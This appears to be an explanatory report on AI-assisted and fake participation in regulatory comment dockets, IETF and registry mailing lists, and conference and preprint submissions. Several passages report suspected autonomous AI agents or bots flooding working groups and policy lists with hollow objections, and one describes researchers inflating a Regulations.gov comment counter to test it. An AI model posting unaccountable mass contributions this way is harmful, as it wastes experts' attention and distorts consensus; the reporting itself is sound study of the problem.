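In 2025, air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area received emails opposing their proposed rules. The emails came through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. Sierra Club (2026) says the Common Sense Coalition ran the campaign, with backing from a business group whose members include Chevron and the Western States Petroleum Association. The Sierra Club called on three district attorneys to investigate.

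The Sierra Club opposes the coalition in the dispute over the rules, but there is also independent evidence. Takemura reports that the San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the comments that appeared under their names. That is more than the three denials in the South Coast case, and it is unlikely that all ten are mistaken. But a rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many people the newspaper asked. The claim that AI was used seems to be based mostly on Speak4's advertising.

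Two county commissioners in North Carolina found a similar problem when they replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline. The constituents named on the emails did not know what the commissioners were talking about. Politicians who never reply to mass-campaign emails would not notice this problem.

### Sign-ins against a Washington State tax

In early 2026 the Washington State Legislature was considering Senate Bill 6346, an income tax on high earners that its supporters call the millionaires tax. Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, wrote that opponents had sent lawmakers tens of thousands of comments in what appeared to be the first campaign "driven by an artificial intelligence-backed system".

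Local reporting shows that these were hearing sign-ins, which are much simpler than comments. Before a committee hearing, anyone can use the Legislature's website to register as "pro" or "con" on a bill. KUOW, a Seattle public radio station, says the totals usually reflect how well interest groups can organise more than they reflect public opinion, though some lawmakers mention them. More than 60,000 people signed in against the bill for its Senate hearing, by the Republicans' count, and the list for the House hearing on 24 February reached about 130,000. The record before this bill was just over 45,000, set by a property tax bill the previous year.

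A widely repeated figure of about 37,000 false submissions comes from Invest in Washington Now, a group that campaigns for the tax. The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, reported that the exact figure, 37,824, was a count of duplicate names among the "con" sign-ins for the House and Senate hearings. Duplicates are not necessarily false, since two people can share a name and someone may sign in twice by accident. Depending on the group's method, the count may also have included people who properly signed in once for each chamber's hearing. Names that appeared more than 100 times are harder to explain innocently.

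The official count was lower. April Berg, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, said at the hearing that an initial review had found over 19,000 duplicates, according to the Everett Post. The check was rough, since Berg told FOX 13 Seattle that staff had done "a quick control f", the keyboard shortcut for searching a page (*WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*). Berg then referred to potentially tens of thousands of instances of "fraudulent or duplicate data" in a statement published by Washington House Democrats (2026). That wording makes it easy to mistake the number of repeated names for the number of frauds.

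There is better evidence that some of the sign-ins were impersonations. The names on the "con" list included Senator Victoria Hunt, who was co-sponsoring the bill. Invest in Washington Now's *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations* also lists a former congressman and the leaders of two unions, and reports that the group confirmed more than 100 false sign-ins over one weekend. Nearly 200 people contacted Berg's side about the problem. Their claims are somewhat credible, since many of them had publicly supported the tax. But 200 is less than 0.2% of the House list. The true number is unknown but probably higher, because most people would never think to look for their own name.

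The published evidence doesn't show who made the false entries. The Spokesman-Review reported that when the story broke, the bill's supporters did not say whether they thought the entries were part of a coordinated campaign. Listing a bill's own sponsor among its opponents would be a clumsy way to fake opposition. Whoever did it may have been entering names without reading them, playing a prank, or even trying to discredit the list of opponents.

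It is also unclear why anyone would have needed an LLM, since there was almost no text to write. According to the talk-radio station KVI, the site only asked users to type in their details and tick a box saying they were not a bot. A short script could have filled in the form if it got past any protection behind the box. An AI agent could have done so too, but duplicate names and impersonated senators are not evidence of one. The Washington Senate Republican Caucus' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* calls the talk of AI bots false and insulting, and says that the Legislature's system has safeguards against them. The reported impersonations suggest that the safeguards were not very good at checking identity, though they may still have stopped bots.

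Berg said that the House Chief Clerk's office was investigating and planning improvements to the system. The office does not appear to have published any findings. The tax became law, and in July 2026 its opponents turned in more than 500,000 signatures for a measure to repeal it, nearly twice the number they needed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *WA income tax foes file signatures to get repeal measure on ballot* (2026). The opposition was therefore large and mostly real, or at least large enough that it did not need invented supporters. The false sign-ins may have hurt the genuine opponents, some of whom resorted to writing "definitely not a bot" next to their names.

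### What the people named can tell investigators

The most direct way to test for a false attribution is to ask people whether they sent the comments, and investigators have done this on dockets of very different sizes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran the largest general check. In June 2019 it began emailing more than 10,000 people who had apparently commented on rules at ten agencies between 2013 and 2017. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) reports that, depending on the agency, 48% to 87% of commenters with email addresses confirmed their comments and 5% to 30% said they had not made them. The margins of error were nine percentage points or less.

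| Who asked, and about which comments | People contacted | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, FCC docket, 2017 | 2,757 | 72% denied the comment |
| Startup Policy Lab, FCC docket, 2017 | 450,000 | 88% of pro-repeal respondents denied it, and 4% of those on the other side |
| GAO, ten federal agencies, 2019 | Over 10,000 | 5% to 30% denied it, depending on the agency |
| South Coast district, CiviClick emails | 172 | 3 of 5 respondents denied it |
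| San Francisco Chronicle, Speak4 emails | Not given | 10 people denied it |

The GAO's figures are a useful baseline because they predate LLMs. A few denials are normal even on dockets that nobody has called fraudulent, and some are probably honest mistakes. The comments were at least a year and a half old when the survey began, and people can easily forget having clicked "send" on an advocacy group's letter. The baseline leaves out many comments because, at eight of the ten agencies, most came without an email address and the GAO had no way to ask about them. The law does not require agencies to collect or verify commenters' identities, and the GAO recommended only that they explain the limits of their data to the public.

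Surveys of this kind also miss comments filed under invented identities, because no one exists to deny having written them. Startup Policy Lab, a research group, asked a random sample of 450,000 FCC commenters whether they had submitted the comment under their name. Only 4% of those on the pro-net-neutrality side said no, and Techdirt concluded that nearly all of the support for the existing rules was real. The Attorney General's office later found more than 9 million fake comments on that side. Startup Policy Lab had noticed that a high proportion of its messages to that side bounced because the addresses were made up. Such surveys therefore work well for detecting campaigns that steal identities, such as the broadband industry's, but badly for detecting those that invent them.

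The 88% figure has a different weakness, since very few people on the pro-repeal side answered. Techdirt took their silence as another sign that the comments were fake. The Attorney General's findings make that plausible for the FCC docket, but silence is poor evidence on its own. In the South Coast case, the same inference would mean that all 167 people who ignored an unexpected email from a government agency were victims of identity theft.

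These methods are not much help in identifying AI-written comments, because a resident who confirms a letter may not know whether a consultant or a language model worded it, and someone whose name was stolen knows even less. Researchers have since run AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a text, on later FCC dockets, but detectors cannot show whether the person named on a comment agreed to its submission.

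Better evidence on both points would have to come from the companies that ran the campaigns. New York's investigators could account for millions of comments because they obtained internal documents and compared the lead generators' claims of consent with the actual sources of the names. An advocacy platform should also have some record of who agreed to a message and what software drafted it. Such records can be false, as LCX's were, so investigators would still need to check a sample with the people named. But they would know the total number of names and the source of each, which the South Coast district did not know when it wrote to the 172 residents.

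## What participants in Internet standards bodies report

Most people who complain about AI-written text in standards bodies have to read it themselves, and they complain under their own names on public mailing lists. They are reliable about what arrived and how much of their time it took, but less so about who or what wrote it, since they mostly judge by style. Because they chose to speak up, their complaints don't measure how common the problem is.

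### The "slop" thread

On 7 February 2026, Nick Hilliard told the IETF's general discussion list that a couple of his working groups had been getting strange, badly thought-through emails that looked as if someone had pasted them from a chatbot. Follow-up messages were peculiarly polite, and either admitted to a gross misunderstanding or denied that anything had been wrong. Hilliard suspected that people were giving a group's discussion to an LLM, asking it to answer the questions, and pasting the answers back, perhaps with a little steering. He did not object to people using an LLM to get over the language barrier. But he expected people to burn out, because a considered reply takes time and thought while an LLM reply takes seconds.

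Moriarty (2026) replied in *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups* that she tells her students she can't be the first person to read their assignments. She said AI-written text that nobody has checked usually takes her much longer to read.

Three days later, in the same thread, Snijders (2026) reported that some groups were getting AI-generated Internet-Drafts and then AI-generated reviews of those drafts, apparently from different "people" (his quotation marks). If he was right, a draft could seem to have attracted interest even though nobody had read it. He called everything he had seen so far garbage and warned that it could easily become a "volumetric attack" on working groups.

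Rob Wilton, whom Snijders was answering, had a better experience. He had just submitted a guidelines document written mostly by AI, after checking and improving it, and had told his reviewers about the AI use. He thought the document was probably much better than his own first attempt would have been. He also doubted that bad AI text would become a serious problem, because a respected participant who kept sending it would soon lose their peers' respect. Snijders replied that there are "zero consequences" after that.

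These accounts are compatible because Wilton checked the draft before he submitted it, while Hilliard and Snijders describe senders who left the checking to everyone else. But the sanction Wilton relies on only works on people with a reputation to lose. It doesn't work on newcomers, who have no reputation yet, or on people who post from throwaway addresses, which they can replace.

Kulawiec (2026) wanted the IETF to ban AI-written contributions. He compared them to spam some 40 years ago, when it was still a small nuisance. He also feared that the pool of expertise would shrink as people wrote less of their own work. Spam grew enormously, but filters have done more than bans to keep email usable. Filters can catch adverts for fake medicine, but there is no obvious equivalent for catching a plausible AI-written objection to a routing protocol.

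The thread had more than 80 messages from about 35 people, less than 1% of those who wrote to IETF lists in 2025. Neither Hilliard nor Snijders named a draft or gave a count. Their testimony is good evidence that experienced people in several groups had encountered the problem, but it can't be used to estimate how common it was.

### Nottingham's talk in Vienna

The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research counterpart, has a group that studies how standards are made. The group held a panel on LLMs in November 2025, and the mood was fairly hopeful. According to Van Meter's *rasprg Meeting Notes*, the speakers discussed making existing standards searchable and using LLMs to review a draft's clarity. Jaime Jiménez, an engineer who chairs a working group, had experimented with LLMs on its drafts. His rule was "do not delegate understanding", and he warned that the errors were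 hard to spot and that agents compounded them. The notes contain no complaints about a flood of drafts.

Eight months later, at the IETF meeting in Vienna, Mark Nottingham spoke to the same group, the IRTF's *Research and Analysis of Standard-Setting Processes Research Group*. Nottingham works on standards at Cloudflare and sits on the Internet Architecture Board, one of the IETF's oversight bodies. The abstract in the agenda describes a community whose value rests on "a finite pool of expert attention". His slides, *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, report that AI-generated drafts were flooding groups, that participants were sending long AI-assisted messages, and that some semi-autonomous or fully autonomous bots appeared to be taking part.

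Nottingham also thought that signs of commitment, such as the effort of writing a draft or taking part in a mailing list, had become less informative. This is the signalling argument from economics, made by someone who has to judge these signs in practice. It now takes work to distinguish a person who uses AI as an assistive technology from one engaged in "cognitive bypassing", or letting the tool do the thinking.

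Nottingham worried more about the IETF's authority, which comes from its experts. LLMs make participation easier for bad actors, people who don't want to put in the effort, and anyone with a passing idea, so the IETF's openness may be a vulnerability. If the experts leave, companies have less reason to bring their work there. Nottingham said it is hard to recommend "taking serious work to a circus".

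The slides contain no counts and state only that the bots "appear" to be participating. Nottingham's position gives him a wider view than most members of a single working group have, but his account is still an impression. Jiménez spoke after him about an attempt to measure AI use in Internet-Drafts.

Nottingham also described specific uses of LLMs that he called "maybe even good – really good". A busy chair can have an LLM draft an agenda, and someone who has missed several months can ask it what happened. An author can test a proposal against views others have already stated before taking up anyone's time. People can translate a discussion into their own language and their reply into English.

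He had also written two tools for people who want to use AI well. The first, ietf-llm, collects mailing lists, meeting transcripts, drafts and other records so that an LLM can search them. A user can ask which objections a proposal is likely to meet, or whether the chairs showed bias at the last meeting. The second, ietf-skill, is a set of written instructions for AI assistants. One part explains how to read the record, for example that agreement among the loudest participants isn't a decision and that nothing is final until Last Call. Another part allows the assistant to draft contributions, but requires a human to send them and be able to understand and defend them. It also forbids invented citations and large numbers of "+1" messages.

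People who already want to behave well will probably benefit most from ietf-llm, but someone who doesn't care can use it just as easily to write a message that cites the right old threads. Familiarity with a group's history used to be fairly good evidence that someone had followed the group. Tools like this will weaken that evidence, though they will also spare the group many questions it has already answered.

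Nottingham doubted that tools would be enough and ended with questions for the IETF. One was whether it is disruptive conduct to point an LLM at a mailing list and have it argue a case by itself. Another was whether it is harassment to call another participant a bot and refuse to answer it. The second question matters for volunteers who want to protect their time without breaking the code of conduct. The IETF met again in November 2026, but there is no readily available account of whether it took up these questions.

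### A reader who disengages and a writer who needs the tool

Stephen Farrell, an IETF participant and researcher at Trinity College Dublin, decided that another participant's messages came from an LLM and stopped answering them. The sender, Chong Feng, had described using AI only to express independently developed ideas. The two then wrote an Internet-Draft together, *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (2026), which covers only discussion, mainly email, and not drafts or finished standards.

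Farrell lists some current tells, including excessive praise for the previous message, oddly frequent use of geometric words such as "seam" and "dimensions", and stock phrases. Some replies also arrive sooner than anyone could have typed them. He is more disturbed by the absence of doubt. People who use these tools don't seem to ask what others meant, perhaps because the tool picks an interpretation and continues as if it were settled. He cannot know what the sender asked the tool to do or whether they read the result. He argues that a reader in that position can have no confidence that they are talking to the person named on the email, and that the only rational response is to treat the message as spam, even if the sender is a real engineer whom everyone knows.

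Feng, who isn't a native English speaker, takes part in several working groups. An AI assistant scans the mailing lists and picks out threads that may need a reply, and Feng reads the original messages. Feng forms an opinion, sometimes asking the AI for the best counterargument, before having it write the reply in English. The drafts tend to be tentative where Feng wants to take a firm position, so they may take several rounds of correction. Feng reads and sends the final version personally.

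Feng also argues that AI can execute ideas but never originate them. That claim is out of date, but the workflow does not depend on it. Even if the AI produced the better idea, the group would still need someone who could explain and defend it.

Both authors contributed to a list of seven risks. A sender may let the tool decide what to believe, and become worse at thinking independently. A sender may not notice that the AI's version of their opinion is more confident or more hedged than their own. A sender may also knowingly send something they don't believe and use the tool to avoid accountability. The text may rely on outdated or invented information. Readers can't easily tell whether someone used AI to express their thinking or to replace it, so they come to distrust careful users along with careless ones. If many people use the tools, their messages start to sound the same and the group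 loses some of its diversity of opinion. If several people rely on the tools in one discussion, the tools may in effect run it and produce gibberish.

Feng and Farrell still disagree about whether it would be good overall if AI-assisted messages had no tells, or recognizable signs of AI use. The draft does not say who takes which side, but their separate sections suggest an answer. Feng is developing an AI agent, Odyssey, that is meant to learn how its user reasons and writes so that its drafts become more like what the user would have written. If it worked, a message without tells would represent its user more accurately. Farrell uses tells to decide whom to answer. Without them, he would have to engage with everyone or find another reason to ignore people, and he admits that ignoring messages won't work if the tools improve enough.

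The tells don't reliably show whether the sender understands the message, which is what Farrell wants to know. A careful author may leave in a stock phrase, and a careless one can avoid the tells by asking for a plainer style. It would be better to follow the draft's own advice and ask senders how they used AI, on the list if necessary, without accusing them. Proposals for compulsory disclosure have a similar weakness to the tells, since John Levine expected the people with the worst AI-written drafts to lie.

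Other participants pointed out that readers learn over years how to interpret a colleague's voice. Using an LLM interferes with this, and a new version of the model may change the voice entirely. LLM use also makes it harder to tell a confused newcomer who is willing to learn from someone who is forwarding output. Working groups need newcomers who are willing to learn, because that is how they get new experts.

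Opinion has nevertheless moved towards Feng's view. APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a blog post from the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes a shift over 18 months to two years. A strong presumption against AI gave way to the view that nobody could prevent its use, and then to suggestions that careful use might be a net benefit. This seems to have happened while complaints were growing, perhaps because people who had got used to AI-assisted writing now objected mainly to unchecked text.

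### Why rough consensus is vulnerable

Under rough consensus, one objection that the group hasn't yet dealt with can be enough to block a proposal, so someone may be able to block it without any supporters. LLMs can write such objections in large numbers. If a committee instead counts its members' votes, 500 pages of AI-written objections waste its time but don't change the count.

LLMs also make the follow-up question that Resnick's chair relied on less useful. Suppose that before LLMs, 90% of people who understood an objection could answer such a question sensibly, compared with 5% of those who didn't. Someone who understood was then 18 times as likely to give a sensible answer. If LLMs let 80% of people who don't understand answer sensibly too, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and the chair learns almost nothing from a sensible answer about whether the person understands. Nottingham's slides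 quote Jon Peterson, who sees LLM-assisted participation as a "direct and obvious threat" to the IETF's motto, "rough consensus and running code".

The threat to running code is less clear. In an April 2026 message to a W3C community group, Christoph set out the view that LLMs speed up standards work because people can produce implementations in hours. Early code can expose a mistake in a specification whether a person or an LLM wrote the code. But a working implementation also used to show that somebody cared enough about a proposal to build it, and one produced in an afternoon is much weaker evidence of that.

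In *Request to Pause the AI Generated Posting*, Burns (2026) told the policy list of AFRINIC, Africa's internet address registry, that only a post's argument matters. AFRINIC isn't a standards body, but it also makes policy by rough consensus. Burns would block people who swamp the list and otherwise treat every AI-written post as if the poster had written it, because he thinks doing anything else would be judging the speaker. Burns later asked on the North American registry's list whether a human needs to do the posting at all, since a human can just repeat an LLM's words.

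Judging an objection on its merits, regardless of who raised it, works when readers can check the objection. A real flaw in a protocol matters even if a bot found it. But many objections are predictions about how a design will perform on real networks, and "This will fail on our network" is evidence only if the speaker has a network. An objector also has to say whether a proposed change would solve the problem. Someone relaying LLM output may not know, and the LLM's next answer may raise a different problem, so the discussion may not reach a resolution.

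Burns was responding to a dispute over a proposal, by then in Last Call, on naming AS-SETs, which are lists of networks that operators use to filter routing information. Co-chair El-Nakhal wrote in *PDWG Co-Chairs communication regarding observed behavior on AFPUB-2026-ASN-001-DRAFT02* (2026) that some opponents were working together, and possibly using AI, to send repetitive and hollow messages. Ben Roberts, another participant, blamed several anonymous Gmail accounts that had no "proof of life" and thought autonomous agents probably ran them. He said the volume had made other people stop reading.

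The evidence that the accounts were coordinated is stronger than the evidence that they were AI agents. Roberts reported that they repeated whole paragraphs word for word. People can do that by copying and pasting, while an LLM could have worded each message differently. El-Nakhal recalled similar behaviour, at a slower pace, in 2020, before chatbots of this kind were available. The harm Roberts describes doesn't depend on who wrote the messages, because a chair can't judge the consensus of a group that has stopped reading.

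### Votes, live meetings and slow procedure

A dispute in the IETF group responsible for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, shows how much protection not counting votes can provide, though nobody has reported it as an AI case. The group was considering a draft on using a new quantum-resistant method without an older one alongside it. When the first *WG Last Call* closed, the largest number of participants wanted to publish the draft as it stood, but the chairs found no consensus.

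By the third last call, in the summer of 2026, people outside the group were campaigning. One participant in a mailing-list thread called *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* complained of "knee-jerk 'votes' from non-participants". Salz (2026), who is revising the IETF's working group guidelines, wrote in the same thread that if dozens of people joined in July just to state their opposition, the chairs were free to ignore them.

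The chairs declared rough consensus on 19 July. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that they put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, the chairs declined to release further analysis. Ivezic, a security consultant, thought the group's decision was defensible but objected to the secrecy, arguing that anyone who publishes a fraction should explain it.

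So chairs can resist a flood of messages, but in this case they did so partly by considering who was speaking. That disadvantages newcomers who have something useful to say, and it relies on a record of participation that an AI agent could build with little effort over a few months. It also conflicts somewhat with Resnick's rule that a chair must address a technical objection even if the objector took no other part in the work. Chairs could follow that rule by disregarding newcomers' votes but not their arguments, though someone would still have to read hundreds of messages to find a new argument.

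Live meetings help more with identity. El-Nakhal notes that AFRINIC's public meetings let people match faces to email addresses, and Farrell and Feng record the suggestion that LLM use is easier to spot in live meetings. But the IETF takes its final decisions by email. Eric Rescorla's prompt for producing meeting minutes with an LLM, published on his blog Educated Guesswork, includes a reminder that consensus "is not judged in IETF meetings". Many contributors also never attend a meeting. According to slides from the July plenary of the IETF (2026), 44% of the 50,000 email addresses across its lists and attendees have never participated in one. The IETF had 1,224 people on site in Vienna and 555 online. If chairs gave much more weight to people they had met, they would bring back an older barrier for those who can't travel or follow fast spoken English, including some of the people LLMs help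 most.

The slow pace of standards work protects better against bad standards than against obstruction. Over a year or two, a weak draft has many chances to fail, and colleagues will probably notice if someone never learns from an answer. But delay is much less of a problem for a person who wants nothing to happen. Last calls are also short (the third one in the TLS group lasted two weeks), so a burst of objections can arrive when the group has least time to sort them. So far, these participants report lost time and lost trust, but none identifies a standard that AI-written text has blocked or made worse.

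Their experience may not carry over to other standards bodies. ISO works through national standards organisations, ETSI and 3GPP work mainly through member organisations, and the IEEE groups behind Ethernet and Wi-Fi give votes to individuals who have attended enough meetings. Someone writing from an anonymous Gmail account would have no influence in most of these bodies, but a delegate could still use AI to submit 30 proposals instead of three, especially if their employer tracks how many they submit.

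## Counts of submissions: how much volumes have grown and why

The IETF's published totals don't show whether the complaints on its mailing lists reflect a general rise in drafts. The IETF counted 3,274 Internet-Drafts for 2025, with each draft counted once regardless of revisions, but no comparable count is readily available for earlier years or for 2026. Even a long series might miss what Snijders described. The IETF had 138 active working groups and averaged about 24 drafts per group, so 30 worthless drafts aimed at one group could double its reading while adding less than 1% to the total.

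Conferences and federal dockets have longer records, and both show large increases in submissions. A good part of that growth came before LLMs could write a passable paper or comment.

### Conference papers

Submissions to ICML rose 277% between 2023 and 2026, from 6,538 to 24,661. Submissions to CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, rose 112% over the same period, from 3,182 to 6,730. These figures come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out with ICML's organisers. Most of ICML's increase came in the final year, when submissions doubled from the 12,107 reported for 2025 in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026).

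NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and 9,122 in 2021. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* reports 30,709 submissions in 2026. The ICLR figures in the table come from *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) and count only papers with public reviewer ratings.

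| Conference | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 4,833 | 6,954 | 11,423 | 18,791 | 40,458 |
| ICML | 6,538 | – | 12,107 | 24,661 | – |
| NeurIPS | – | 15,671 | 21,575 | 30,709 | – |
| CHI | 3,182 | – | – | 6,730 | – |

Published totals for the same conference often differ, mostly because people count at different stages. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites the organisers' figure of 19,525 valid submissions to ICLR 2026, of which 13,763 remained to be accepted or rejected. Comparing one year's submissions with another year's decisions could therefore create or hide a 40% change. For NeurIPS 2024, Boos gives 17,491 instead of 15,671, probably because the larger figure includes another track. With the larger figure, growth to 2025 is 23% instead of 38%. For ICML 2026, *Rejoinder* (2026) gives 26,600, about 8% more than Kim and colleagues. None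 of these discrepancies is large enough to cast doubt on a tripling.

ICLR has the most useful record for separating growth before chatbots from growth after them. It had 1,565 reviewed submissions in 2019, according to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), and the total had tripled by the 2023 conference, an average increase of 33% a year. Chatbots did not contribute to that growth, because papers for the 2023 conference were submitted in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. At the same rate, ICLR 2027 would have had about 15,000 papers. It had 40,458, roughly 25,000 more than the earlier trend explains. Even using the faster growth of 2023 to 2025, which was 54% a year, Arbuzov and colleagues find about 14,000 more papers in 2027 than the trend would give. They note that a common explanation is that AI has made writing easier, but that their data do not test this.

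Between 2023 and 2025, when ICLR's rating scale stayed the same, the number of papers grew 2.4-fold, but the number with an average rating of at least "marginally above" the acceptance threshold grew by only about 50%. The proportion of very low ratings stayed at around a third. So either the additional papers were mostly middling, or reviewers had become more reluctant to give high marks. Neither possibility fits a surge in obviously bad papers, at least up to 2025.

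Reviewer lists at ICLR and NeurIPS have grown faster than submissions, but the number of area chairs has not kept up. Based on counts in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), ICLR's submissions grew by 60% between 2024 and 2025 and its reviewer list by 105%, while NeurIPS's submissions grew by 38% and its list by 50%. Submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1 at ICLR and from 11.2 to 13.0 at NeurIPS. Some listed reviewers may also have little experience or little time. *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo, 2026) quotes a complaint by CHI's organisers of a "collapse in reviewer recruitment" and cites a 56% rise in submissions in 2025 to UIST, a smaller conference in the same field.

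By ICLR 2027, the amount of reading per paper had fallen, as the theory predicts. On 6 November 2026 its papers had an average of 3.1 reviews, compared with 3.8 to 4.1 in the four previous years, although some reviews may have been late. At three hours each, the reviews already posted amount to about 188 working years. Arbuzov and colleagues used the ratings to simulate which papers are accepted. In their model, the 2023 conference rejected 13% of the papers that many independent reviewers would agree belonged in the top tenth, and the 2027 conference rejected 25%. Because the standard is agreement among reviewers, the simulation doesn't count mistakes that all reviewers share. They attribute most of the last year's damage to fewer reviews and a new rating scale with only four levels, which left a fifth of all papers tied exactly at the cutoff.

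### Preprints

arXiv is a server where researchers post papers without peer review, after a check by volunteer moderators. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. arXiv began limiting submissions per author on 1 October, and then had a record 42,152 that month, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports.

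These figures are better evidence of a change in how people write than the conference totals are. Boboris says open-access repositories in general are seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author per month, which an influx of new authors alone would not produce. But Boboris gives no figures for output per author, and arXiv's staff encounter the most prolific submitters more often than the rest.

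### Comments on federal rules

Published comments on Regulations.gov averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, calculated these averages from 19.77 million comments across 62,432 rulemaking dockets. They found that more dockets alone did not explain the growth.

LLMs did not cause the first of these increases, which was about sixfold. Some of it only reflects agencies moving to the website, which opened in 2003, and uploading old records with unreliable dates. The timing of the second increase is less clear because its ten-year average includes three years after ChatGPT. If comments had stayed at 279,000 a year until the end of 2022, the next three years would have had to average about 4.4 million a year to produce that ten-year average. But subtracting the comments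 in all three periods from the dataset's total leaves at most about 2 million for 2026, up to early November. Unless comments rose sharply in 2023 and then fell sharply, much of the second increase must also have come before capable LLMs.

The mean is about 317 comments per docket, but most dockets get far fewer and a handful get hundreds of times as many, so the average is a poor guide to what any one agency will receive. A single large controversy can also change a whole year's total. Marcum and Paine find that the distribution roughly follows a power law, in which the number of dockets falls by a fixed proportion each time the number of comments doubles. A strict power law doesn't fit recent years, and a lognormal curve, which makes enormous dockets somewhat rarer, fits about as well. Dockets with thousands of comments used to be rare but are becoming more common.

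Marcum and Paine's dataset leaves out the most famous case, the FCC's 2017 net neutrality docket, which alone drew more comments than the entire dataset contains. The docket is missing because the FCC runs its own comment system, as do the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve Board. In all, 129 agencies don't take part in Regulations.gov. Had the docket been included, the record year for federal comments would have been 2017, well before ChatGPT, mostly because of fake comments that people made without LLMs.

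Counts of published comments can also understate the number submitted, because agencies withhold some comments and the Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical copies. The website shows a separate figure for comments received, but until September 2026 anyone could change it.

### The counter on Regulations.gov

The form asked commenters who attached a file whether it held the views of several people or organisations. Anyone who answered yes could enter the number represented, from 1 to 999,999, and the site added it to the docket's total. The question made sense because an organisation might upload its members' letters in one file, but nothing checked the number against the file.

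Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, tested whether one submission could inflate the comment count on a Bureau of Land Management docket about land with wilderness characteristics. On the morning of 16 July 2026, the docket showed 310 comments. They submitted one comment with an attachment and falsely said that it represented 999,999 entities. The next day the docket showed more than a million comments received, with 301 posted. Anyone who looked only at the total would have seen the appearance of mass participation, which the broadband industry's campaign had needed millions of stolen names to create.

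Haddad and Marcum were investigating a rule on federal grants proposed by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). News organisations including the New York Times had reported that the rule had received 500,000 comments. OMB had posted only a tenth as many when Haddad and Marcum began, and the pattern of arrivals and postings did not suggest a backlog of 450,000. By October OMB had posted 164,654, while the comment counter still showed 496,606. There had been a backlog, but it was much smaller than the press reports implied.

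Haddad and Marcum concluded that the reported comments were probably not real. That may be too strong for the missing 332,000, because an advocacy group that attached a petition with 300,000 genuine signatures and reported the number honestly would have created much the same gap. A reader who replied to their article had audited attachments from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and found inflated numbers only from submitters that were not legitimate organisations. As the site's help page more or less explained, the counter measured the number of people represented, but reporters took it for the number of comments. Because anyone could enter a false number, it was useless as a measure of either.

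Other dockets have gaps between comments received and comments posted that are much harder to explain innocently. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, compared the two counts for a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. The counts were close in most cases, but an aviation maintenance order for a single Airbus Canada model showed 656,575 received and 4 posted, and a copyright rule about paying royalties online showed 91,510 received and none posted. They couldn't prove that anyone had inflated these totals, but could think of no other cause.

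The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026. Marcum and Haddad established the date from archived copies of the site's code. A copy saved at 12:15 that afternoon still had the question, but the next, saved about three hours later, did not. On 10 September the GSA rewrote the label, which now describes the number of submissions received, "including unpublished". It did not correct the old totals, and the test docket still showed 1,037,743 comments in October. Anyone who compares dockets from before and after the repair could therefore wrongly conclude that public interest had fallen.

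The reader who did the audit thought the GSA should have kept bulk uploads for registered organisations. If a group can no longer report its supporters in one file, it may tell each of them to file separately, which makes more work for officials. Totals could therefore rise over the next few years partly because of the repair. Marcum and Paine's yearly averages are unaffected by the counter's flaw because they are based only on published comments, but they would include those separate filings.

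### How much LLMs add to a researcher's output

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure how LLMs affect scientific output. The researchers collected 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv and the social-science server SSRN. To detect LLM use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They treated an author as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract was sufficiently similar to the rewritten ones, then compared how many papers adopters and similar non-adopters posted each month before and after that date.

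Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN relative to non-adopters. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core AI subfields, so the boom in AI research can't explain the increase. The gains were largest for authors who probably found English hardest. On bioRxiv, they were 89% for people with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40% for people with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to first language, but a tool that mainly saved writing time would produce this pattern.

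The study can't show that LLMs caused the increase, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher with three papers to finish has more reason to try an LLM than one with none. The method can date adoption only to a month in which the author posted something, so it tends to place adoption in busy periods. It also misses anyone who edits the LLM's text heavily, and it can't tell which co-author used the tool. The results held up under different detection thresholds, but that doesn't remove the bias from who adopts LLMs or how adoption is dated.

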